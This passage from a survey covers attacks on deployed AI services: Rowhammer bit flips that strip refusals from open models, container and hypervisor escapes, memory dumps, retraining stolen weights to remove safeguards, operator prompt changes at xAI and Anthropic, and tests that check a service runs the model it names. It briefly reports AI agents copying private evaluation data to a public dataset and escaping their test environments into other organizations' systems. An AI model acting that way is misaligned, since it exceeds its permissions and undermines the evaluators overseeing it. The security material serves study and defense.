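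All of these attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) memory was off. ECC stores check bits alongside the data. On the A6000 it appears to use 8 check bits for every 16 bytes, which lets the hardware repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. This was a good defense while flips were rare, because two were unlikely to land in the same block. If *n* flips land at random among *B* blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about *n*²/(2*B*). The four banks in the GPUHammer test held about 34 million blocks, so the chance that any two of eight flips shared a block was about one in a million.

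Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, greatly increased the number of flips. They compared their results with published figures for the earlier attacks, all measured with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

Any differences between the individual cards that teams used are unlikely to account for much of a 7,000-fold increase. A related card, the A5000, had about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, not far below the 550,000 that researchers have reached on ordinary computer memory. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about 57,000 flips in four banks. The formula predicts 49 pairs for that many flips, and the researchers found 53.

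The researchers then turned ECC on. Over several days they caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the hardware detected but could not repair, about one an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, so an attacker could use these errors to keep a service offline. But the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error. If the IOMMU is off, the attacker's program can use a corrupted page table in that time to take over the host.

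They also found one block with three flips. The hardware treated these as a single error elsewhere in the block, so it flipped a fourth bit that had been correct and recorded a successful repair. The system didn't crash, and the researchers got root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The preparation took four days and the final step took less than two minutes.

### How far the two lines of research have met

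In a second experiment in *PrisonBreak*, Coalson and colleagues used real Rowhammer flips on an A6000 to remove refusals from five open models. The card had only ten weak cells in the banks they tested, and the attack used two of them, placing different weights on the same cells in turn. After 19 to 25 flips, the models gave harmful answers to between 69% and 91% of the requests, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average. An attacker can therefore remove a language model's safety training on real hardware, but the experiment depended on conditions that do not hold everywhere.

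The largest models mostly run on data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. GPUHammer found no bit flips on one such GPU, the A100, and GPUThor found none on another, the A30. GPUThor also found none on several newer cards without HBM, including the L4 and L40. These results are only moderately reassuring, because the researchers had developed their methods on other memory. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, using laboratory equipment that controls the chips directly, so the cells themselves are not immune. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that GPUs from four generations may be affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell generations used in data centers.

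*PrisonBreak* also assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and can influence where they sit in memory. Knowing the weights is realistic for a service built on an open model. For a secret model, the attacker would have to steal the weights or have access to a closely related model. Influencing where the weights sit depends on memory-management software that promptly reuses space another program has just freed.

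The attacker's program must also share a GPU with the victim's model. Some cloud services allow this by letting customers take turns on the same GPU. A company that fills whole servers with its own model doesn't share its GPUs with other customers. It may still run a malicious software package, but if that package is part of the inference software, it can edit the weights directly, as Stojaczyk and Tinoco's library did, so the attacker doesn't need Rowhammer.

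Page-table attacks make some of these conditions less important. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory doesn't have to find 25 suitable bits near weak cells and could instead make the kind of precise edit described in the previous section. GPUBreach used this access to lower accuracy, not to remove refusals, but removing them would mostly require combining published methods.

For the chemistry tutor, the risk depends mainly on who serves the model. Published attacks don't reach a large provider that runs a secret model on its own HBM servers. If the tutor uses an open model from a small hosting company that shares workstation cards among customers, the conditions could be close to those in *PrisonBreak*.

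### Defenses

Defenses inside the model have done poorly against attackers who know about them. Coalson and colleagues tried limiting every weight to its layer's original range, which cut the rate of harmful answers from 87% to 10%. When they looked for flips that stayed within the range, the rate rose to 70%. Telling the model to consider the user's intention before answering worked slightly better at first, but failed almost completely against flips chosen with that instruction in mind. Reloading the weights from a clean file removes the flips, but the attacker can start again.

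Separating customers is more dependable. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory so that different customers' data never share a bank, and its confidential computing mode gives each customer at least one whole GPU. According to the GPUHammer team, either would stop one customer from using the team's method to flip bits in another's model. Neither has been available on every card, and separation alone does not stop a program from attacking the page tables of a GPU it has to itself.

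As longer-term hardware fixes, GPUThor recommends stronger error correction and memory chips that count how often each row is activated, so that they can refresh its neighbors in time. Until those are available, operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which ordinary wear would rarely cause. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so operators need to check it often.

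NVIDIA's main advice has been to turn ECC on. Amir (2026) pointed out in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that by September 2026 the company had been giving this advice for a year. The GPUThor team reported its findings to NVIDIA in April 2026 and kept them private until late August, when NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice. Turning ECC on is still worthwhile because it blocks the easier attacks and turns most of the remaining errors into crashes that an operator will notice. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the card's memory.

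Many operators leave ECC off to avoid those drawbacks, and their customers may not be able to turn it on. The GPUThor team could test ECC only on the A6000 in its own laboratory, because it rented the other three cards from a cloud company that did not let customers turn ECC on.

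## Breaking out of a shared cloud server and copying its memory

A customer who rents part of a GPU server may be able to reach another customer's model through flaws in the software that keeps customers apart, without flipping any bits. *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025 by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, describes one such flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to a server's GPUs.

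### How a container got control of its host

A container looks like a separate computer from the inside, because the kernel hides the rest of the server. A program may even have root access inside its container, but that access is not supposed to extend outside it.

A container that runs an AI model needs access to the GPU, which the host's driver controls. Each time such a container starts, NVIDIA's toolkit sets up this access by running small helper programs on the host with full privileges. One of these helpers took some of its settings from the container's image, the package of files that the customer writes and the host uses to build the container. The helper also looked for files in the container's folder. Linux has a setting that makes a program load an extra code library before it does anything else. A customer could therefore put a library in the image, add this setting and ask the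 cloud service to start the container, and the host would run the customer's code as root.

The attack took the library and three lines of instructions. In Wiz's demonstration, the library ran a command that reports which user is running it, then saved the output to a file on the host, which is enough to prove root access. Wiz didn't go on to steal a model, but an attacker with root access could do so with ordinary administrative tools, or could alter the weights as Eclypsium did. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's advisory, which lists "data tampering" and "information disclosure" among the possible results.

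Nobody seems to have caught an attacker using the flaw before it became public. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that rates the technical impact as "total" and lists no known exploitation. CISA made this assessment on July 18, 2025, three days after NVIDIA's bulletin, so it doesn't cover any later attacks on servers that operators were slow to update.

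### Why one flaw exposed many clouds

Competing cloud services buy their GPUs from NVIDIA and use NVIDIA's toolkit to share them out, so they all had the same flaw at the same time. A developer who distrusted one provider could easily have switched to another with the same problem. Wiz, which sells cloud security, calls the toolkit the backbone of many managed GPU services across all the major cloud providers and estimates that the flaw could have affected thousands of organizations.

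The risk was greatest at services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. An attacker there also needs a container on the same server as the victim, and can improve the odds by starting many containers. If the victim's model runs on 1% of a cloud's servers and the cloud places each new container at random, an attacker who starts 100 containers has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of sharing a server with the victim at least once.

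A provider that runs only its own containers has no such neighbors, but its staff could still download a malicious image from a public collection. A firewall doesn't help much in that case, because the attack arrives inside the image.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on May 17, 2025, at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate new attacks. NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could switch off the vulnerable helper.

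Wiz had found another flaw in the same toolkit in 2024 that allowed a full takeover of the host, and had used similar escapes to reach customer data at DigitalOcean and Replicate. Replicate, the hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash, but the hash would still match after another customer on the same server had copied the model.

### Escaping from a virtual machine

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. This is good advice because a virtual machine has its own kernel, so a customer who breaks out of a container inside it still has to defeat the hypervisor.

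Attackers have defeated hypervisors too. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) describes three flaws in VMware's ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies use. ESXi runs a separate helper process on the host for each virtual machine. One flaw leaks memory from that process, another lets an attacker run code in it, and the third lets that code break out into the host's kernel. Broadcom, which owns VMware, had information that attackers were already using all three when it released the fixes on March 4, 2025. To start, an attacker needs administrator rights inside a virtual machine. This protects a company whose staff have limited accounts, but a cloud customer normally has those rights on the machine it rents.

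In December 2025 the security company Huntress interrupted an intrusion by attackers who had a complete toolkit for escaping from ESXi. Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* reports that the toolkit worked on 155 ESXi builds and probably used the same three flaws. One component dates from November 2023, which suggests that the toolkit's makers may have known of the flaws more than a year before Broadcom did. After an escape, the toolkit installed a backdoor that communicated through a private channel between virtual machines and the hypervisor, which network monitoring can't detect. The victim was an ordinary corporate network, and Huntress thinks the attack could have ended in ransomware. This is good evidence that attackers escape from virtual machines in practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen an AI model this way.

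New flaws keep appearing. At Pwn2Own Berlin, where Wiz demonstrated its container escape, other contestants successfully attacked ESXi, and VMware (2025) announced the fixes in July. On November 24, 2026, Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026) listed 23 more flaws across VMware's products. According to *VMware Updates Patch Critical ESX, vCenter Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), some could let an attacker run code on the host.

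### Getting in through the management controller

An attacker can bypass both the container and the hypervisor by going through the baseboard management controller (BMC), the server's small computer for remote administration. The BMC keeps running when the server is switched off, and the operator's normal security monitoring often doesn't cover it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used BMC firmware package and working exploits for nine of them.

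Several of the flaws were elementary. The controller took slightly longer to reject a username if its first letters were right, so the researchers could work out valid names from the response times. It encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. Another flaw let the researchers run their own code during a login attempt, before the controller had checked any password. The firmware also lacked the standard protections that make such flaws hard to exploit.

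Once they controlled the BMC, the researchers used its remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started up. This gave them a command line on the host without needing a password. The host's disk was unencrypted, so they could read its files, which on an inference server could include the model's weights.

As with the container toolkit, many servers depended on the same supplier, because companies across the industry use this firmware from American Megatrends. American Megatrends has fixed the flaws with NVIDIA's help. NVIDIA advises operators to keep BMCs on a separate network, which makes the attack much harder because the attacker first has to get into that network.

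### What a copy of memory contains

An attacker who has root on the host or controls the hypervisor can take a memory dump, a copy of everything in memory at one moment. Encrypting files and network traffic doesn't protect the data in memory, because a program ordinarily has to decrypt data before using it. An inference server's memory typically holds the following:

| Contents | Why the server needs them in readable form | What the attacker gains |
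|---|---|---|
| Weights | The GPU uses them to compute every answer | A working copy of the model |
| Decryption keys | The server uses them to open stored files, including the weights | Access to anything else that the same keys protect |
| System prompt | The model processes it before each conversation | The operator's exact instructions, to search for gaps |
| User conversations | The model needs the earlier messages to write the next one | Users' private information, and any test questions an evaluator is sending |
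| Filter settings, if the filters run on the same server | The filters compare each message with them | The exact point at which a filter blocks a request |

In a submission to the UK government, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) points out that a memory dump gives a perfect copy of the weights, whereas extracting a model through API queries is slow. It also warns that AI agents keep passwords and long histories of personal data in memory. The consortium promotes encrypted memory as the remedy, so it has an interest in the problem, but these points follow from how inference works. The copy matches only the served version of the model, which may be compressed. The attacker also has to copy both the GPU's memory and the main memory, then put the pieces in order.

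Some attacks leak memory too slowly to steal a model. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, in which a rented virtual machine exploits how a processor guesses its next instructions to read the hypervisor software's memory. VMScape reads 32 bytes per second, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights is 140 gigabytes, so copying it at that speed would take about 139 years. Someone with root access could send the same model over a 10-gigabit connection in about two minutes, although an attentive operator might notice the transfer.

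An encryption key, however, may be only 32 bytes long. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the researchers extracted one in 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. An attacker who also has the encrypted weights file, perhaps from a poorly guarded backup, can use its key to decrypt the weights. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections, which Linux now applies to this case, stop the attack on Intel processors.

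### How a stolen copy leads to harmful behavior

A stolen copy of a model runs without the provider's filters, and the provider can't monitor its use or close the thief's account. A test of Claude Fable 5.2 with its extra safeguards on, for example, would provide little information about a stolen copy of its weights.

The copy still has its safety training at first, but a little retraining can remove it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which helps researchers measure how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, includes a training set of 51 requests for removing them. The research mostly concerns models that anyone can download. A thief has the same access to a stolen model, though running a very large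 one also takes expensive hardware.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses these findings to argue that keeping weights secret misses the real problem, because many companies let customers retrain closed models through an API, which can also remove safeguards. That is true, but a company that offers retraining can inspect the examples, refuse suspicious ones and shut down the resulting model, none of which it can do with a stolen copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly notes that removing safeguards from published weights costs less and can't be undone. The argument against focusing on secrecy is stronger when a free model is about as capable as the stolen one, since a thief then gains little, so theft matters most for models well ahead of anything people can download.

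A stolen copy can also help someone attack the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use downloadable models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to study because the provider monitors their use. A thief has the closed model itself, so they can test millions of prompts on it in private, using the stolen system prompt and filter settings, and then send the provider only the ones that work.

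This could raise the tutor's violation rate even though the provider is serving exactly the model the evaluator tested. The formula from the first section still applies if *q* stands for the share of dangerous requests that use one of the thief's prompts. With the same figures as before, the overall rate again rises to about 0.7%. Checking the weights against their hash wouldn't detect the problem, because the weights haven't changed. The provider may be able to block the prompts once it sees them in use.

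Leaked test questions make later evaluations less reliable. If the questions become public, developers may train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and it will then do better on those questions than on similar ones. Suppose a model violates its rules on 1% of dangerous requests, but never on the 40% of test questions that leaked. The evaluator will measure a rate of 0.6% and may report an improvement that users won't see. An evaluator who suspects a leak can write new questions and compare the scores, but this takes time and, for specialized subjects, experts.

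Test material has already leaked through a security breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running on one of the company's models copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, into a public dataset. OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems, though in Anthropic's case the escape was not deliberate. The system under test may therefore threaten the infrastructure on which the test depends.

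## Changes made by the operator at xAI and Anthropic in 2025

The company that serves a model has more access to it than any of the attackers described so far. Its engineers routinely change the system prompt, the filters and the routing (the software that decides which server answers each request). Any of these changes can alter the model's behavior without changing the weights that an evaluator tested. This happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and at Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies' own explanations.

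### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to people who tag it on the social network X, which xAI owns. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of someone who had asked about a baseball player's salary.

According to xAI's explanation, reprinted by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the added text or explain how the review failed.

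Users noticed almost immediately because the replies were out of place. Platformer reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted its explanation.

Something similar had happened in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the software developer Willison, quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In May, someone could still change, without approval, what Grok told everyone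 on X.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

### Old instructions in July 2025

Less than eight weeks later, on July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave instructions for harming a particular person, as The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* describes. According to a series of xAI posts summarized in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code "upstream" of the bot had added a set of old instructions to the model's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update was active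 for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X. xAI said the cause was independent of the language model and that no other service using its models was affected.

xAI's engineers searched for the harmful instructions by removing lines and retesting Grok. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Grok then matched the earlier posts in a conversation when it should have refused, so it answered extremist posts with extremist replies.

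xAI says that it normally tests a new model on its own and then again when connected to the bot, with the bot's system prompt in place. That is a sensible procedure, and better than testing the model alone. But the July update changed the instructions on a bot that was already running, so the results of any earlier test no longer described it.

xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt that weekend. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out, a new line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and the antisemitic posts followed. According to The Wall Street Journal, xAI uploaded the line on July 6 and removed it on the evening of July 8. Since xAI withdrew both this line and the old instructions, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The company's experiments are the best evidence for its account,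 but only xAI was in a position to run them.

### What became of xAI's promises

Publishing the prompts did not expose the July problem. Willison searched their GitHub history for the line about offending people and did not find it. Anyone who relied on GitHub that night would have read a different prompt from the one Grok was using. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever the company deployed a change. Even automatic publishing might have missed the old instructions, because other code added them.

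xAI did keep publishing for a while. In mid-July it changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, partly to stop the model from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) links to the published change. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described regular releases that November. But in September 2026 the GitHub page of xAI gave November 18, 2025, as the date of the last update to the prompts. It's possible that nobody changed a prompt in those ten months, but very unlikely for a chatbot under active development. The promise to show the public every change has almost certainly lapsed.

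It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise about review, because the company has not said whether anyone reviewed the July update. The promise covered edits to the prompt, but the update was a code change that added text to the prompt, so xAI may have followed the wording of its new rule even without a review.

The monitoring team was too slow. By xAI's account, staff saw the bad responses on the morning of July 8, hours after the update, and switched the bot off at about 3:13 that afternoon. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's first public response, which said the company had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it find problems quickly. This suggests that users found at least some of the posts before xAI's monitors did.

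### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three separate faults, none of which involved a bypassed review or an offensive instruction. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the faults in detail.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
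| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from August 5; first fix September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (August 31) |
| A wrong setting made the servers produce stray characters and errors | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25–September 2 | Anthropic gave no figure |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; possibly Opus 3, until September 12, and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic gave no figure |

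Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers it was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and those requests got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load among its servers sent many more requests there. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was much rarer on Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

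The second fault inserted stray characters into answers from servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the inference software picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very rare, so a user who wrote in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. According to the status notice for Opus 4.1, which Willison quotes, the fault lasted 56.5 hours and came from an update to the inference software.

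**Missing tokens.** The third fault began with an attempt to fix an older one. Claude calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) sometimes had the chip run later steps in 32 bits. Suppose, for illustration, that the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step sets a cutoff at 0.4010 and another compares the rounded number with it, the token falls below the cutoff and is dropped. Anthropic had worked around such errors in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens could return completely wrong results, but only when the server processed certain numbers of requests together.

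Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before it deploys a change, then tries the change on a small group of users. All three faults got through. The company gives several reasons:

- Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could still pass a test.
- The evaluations were noisy, so a small drop looked like chance.
- The compiler bug came and went depending on what the chip had just been doing, and even on whether debugging tools were on.
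- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

A rough calculation shows that test noise can hide a routing fault. Suppose a model passes 70% of a set of programming tasks normally and 50% when its requests go to the wrong servers. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, too little to detect on a test of 1,000 tasks, where the standard error is about 1.4 points. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests affected, the average would fall by 3.2 points. That is just about detectable, but only if the evaluator ran the test in that hour and through the same routing as users' requests.

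The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server would probably be sent back there for follow-ups. If the system routes 100 test questions independently, and each has a 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, there is a 55% chance that at least one does. If the other 99 always go to the same server as the first, that chance is 0.8%.

Anthropic wrote about the quality of Claude's answers but did not report whether the faults changed how often Claude complied with harmful requests. The third fault could plausibly have done so, because refusals often begin with a very predictable word. If the fault removed that word, Claude would have had to begin its answer another way, perhaps by complying. It could equally have begun another refusal, so this is only a reason to test for an effect.

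Only unauthorized changes breach integrity. Authorized staff made Anthropic's changes, so none of them breached it, and neither did xAI's published line about politically incorrect claims. Integrity is therefore not enough to ensure that the results of a behavioral evaluation apply to the system people use. The operator also has to leave the tested system unchanged or test it again after each change.

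### Similar incidents in 2026

Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. But in March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained for weeks. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that this time the model's serving software was working properly and the problems were in the product built on the model. A test that called the API directly would not have detected these problems.

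On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, to make it faster. It told users about the change and reversed it on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its choices. On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words.

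The deletion bug passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. After users complained, the company took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The word limit also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the limit four days after introducing it. The company now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

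Other changes in 2026 were deliberate. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 silently sent some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card, but users learned of it only when readers found the passage. After a backlash, the company promised to be more open. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company likewise sent some requests that looked like hacking from GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, to the older GPT-5.2. When this began, user notices about the switch were only planned, according to a message in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Both companies had safety reasons for rerouting requests, but testers who didn't know about it could not account for it in their scores.

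Grok had other problems whose causes are less clear. X investigated a series of racist replies in March, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that the chatbot sent some users gibberish in August, which xAI called a temporary bug. The racist replies could have come from the model's training or from users' prompts rather than from a change by the operator.

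### Whether review rules, logs and reputation are enough

One can make a reasonable case that internal controls make outside verification unnecessary, though neither company has claimed this. Operators have to change their systems, sometimes within hours, to block a new attack or repair a fault, and freezing a system after its evaluation would leave users with known problems. Review catches most bad changes before release. Engineers can use logs to find and reverse the rest, as when xAI identified the time of the May change to within minutes. A company that serves a bad model also loses customers, so it has a strong incentive to fix problems quickly. The two Grok incidents lasted hours, and Anthropic eventually found all six of its problems.

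Review did poorly in these cases, though. Someone bypassed it at xAI in May, and at Anthropic a bug passed several rounds of it in 2026. A company can make review harder to bypass by having its software reject any change that a second person has not approved. This would have helped in May, if the missing approval was the only gap. It would not have helped with the deletion bug, which reviewers had looked at and missed. (Anthropic later gave the same code to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found the bug, so automated review may improve.)

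Review also can't restrain the people who set the rules. If a company's leadership wants the chatbot to express a certain political view, one employee will follow procedure and add the instruction, and another will approve it. Employees can object, but they may be punished for it. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) describes testimony to the New York City Council with similar allegations. These are one side's claims, but they are a reason not to count on internal objections.

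Procedures can also lapse without customers knowing. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that this happened at xAI's online encyclopedia. Grokipedia is a different product from the chatbot, but xAI runs both.

Logs are more useful, mainly after someone has noticed a problem. They helped xAI and Anthropic work out when each change began, and so which users it might have affected. But each company controls its own logs and decides what to release, so a customer can't use them to check a company's denial. The public record of Grok's prompts left out the instructions that xAI blamed.

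Concern for reputation does have some effect, but it can also delay an admission. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, was glad that the company published its first postmortem in such detail, even though its reputation for reliability had suffered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that in 2026 the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency, pointing out that it announced some of the changes and documented the causes in full. Some customers had canceled their subscriptions by then.

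A change also harms a company's reputation only if people notice it. Almost all the incidents here came to light because users saw strange posts, foreign characters or bad code, so they are little evidence of how often operators make subtler changes. If a change made the chemistry tutor a little readier to explain dangerous reactions, most students would never ask about those reactions, and those who wanted the answer would have no reason to report it.

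Internal controls are therefore useful, especially against careless mistakes, but the tutor's developer can't use them to check the provider's claims. It would help somewhat if more companies published their prompts. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts of its chat products. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's published updates do not apply to its API, which the tutor uses. As the July incident showed, a customer who reads a published prompt still needs independent evidence, from outside tests or from the hardware, that the server is using it.

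## Testing from outside whether a service runs the model it names

An outside test of a service needs something to compare the service with. If the chemistry tutor runs on an open model, its developer can download the published weights, run them on a rented GPU and compare that copy's answers with the service's. If the tutor gets a closed model through a reseller, the developer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the model's maker. A developer who buys a closed model directly from its maker has no independent copy, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

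A language model selects each token partly at random and rarely produces the same paragraph twice, so comparing single answers proves little. The tests compare batches of answers instead.

### Comparing two batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, then calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if both batches came from the same model.

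To measure the difference, the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let *A* be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, *B* for two answers from the service, and *C* for one answer from each. Then

difference = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

An auditor can compare a service with a trusted copy of the model by measuring how often their answers to the same prompt match. The auditor adds the match rate for two answers from the copy to the rate for two from the service, then subtracts twice the rate for one answer from each. The result is zero if the two sources behave identically. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word color. The copy answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%, while the service answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%. Two answers from the copy match 82% of the time, two from the service 52%, and one from each 58%, so the difference is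 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. To decide whether a difference is suspicious, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both batches drawn from the trusted copy, and flags the service if its figure is higher than 95% of the results.

With 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It almost always detected a completely different model, but it detected a swap between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B only 76% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that an ordinary retraining run that removes a model's safeguards might be detectable from answers about unrelated subjects.

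In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, a connection the paper discloses. The researchers did not share their results with any of the providers before publication. The test can't distinguish compression from a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting, so a failure was not proof of cheating. The results are too old to guide a choice of provider today, but they showed that services selling the same open model often behaved differently.

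### Substitutes that are harder to catch

A provider that wants to save money without getting caught can lightly compress the model or use a different one for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods against such providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize the model's writing | 48–52% accuracy in telling original models from 8-bit versions, where guessing gives 50% |
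| Ask the model what it is | Less than 5% success on questions about size or compression; a system prompt can also make it give another model's name |
| Run a standard benchmark | Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version 77.8% |
| Model Equality Testing | No better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version |

Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power to detect compressed versions of smaller models, even when the compressed version answered every request. Gao and colleagues reported a far higher median power, but their median also covers watermarks and heavier compression.

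Honest providers make detection harder still, because they choose different temperatures (how much randomness goes into picking each token), penalize repetition to different degrees and add default system prompts. A test strict enough to catch a small substitution may also flag many of them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate the two effects. Their method has a local copy of the claimed model read each answer and calculate

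*z* = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

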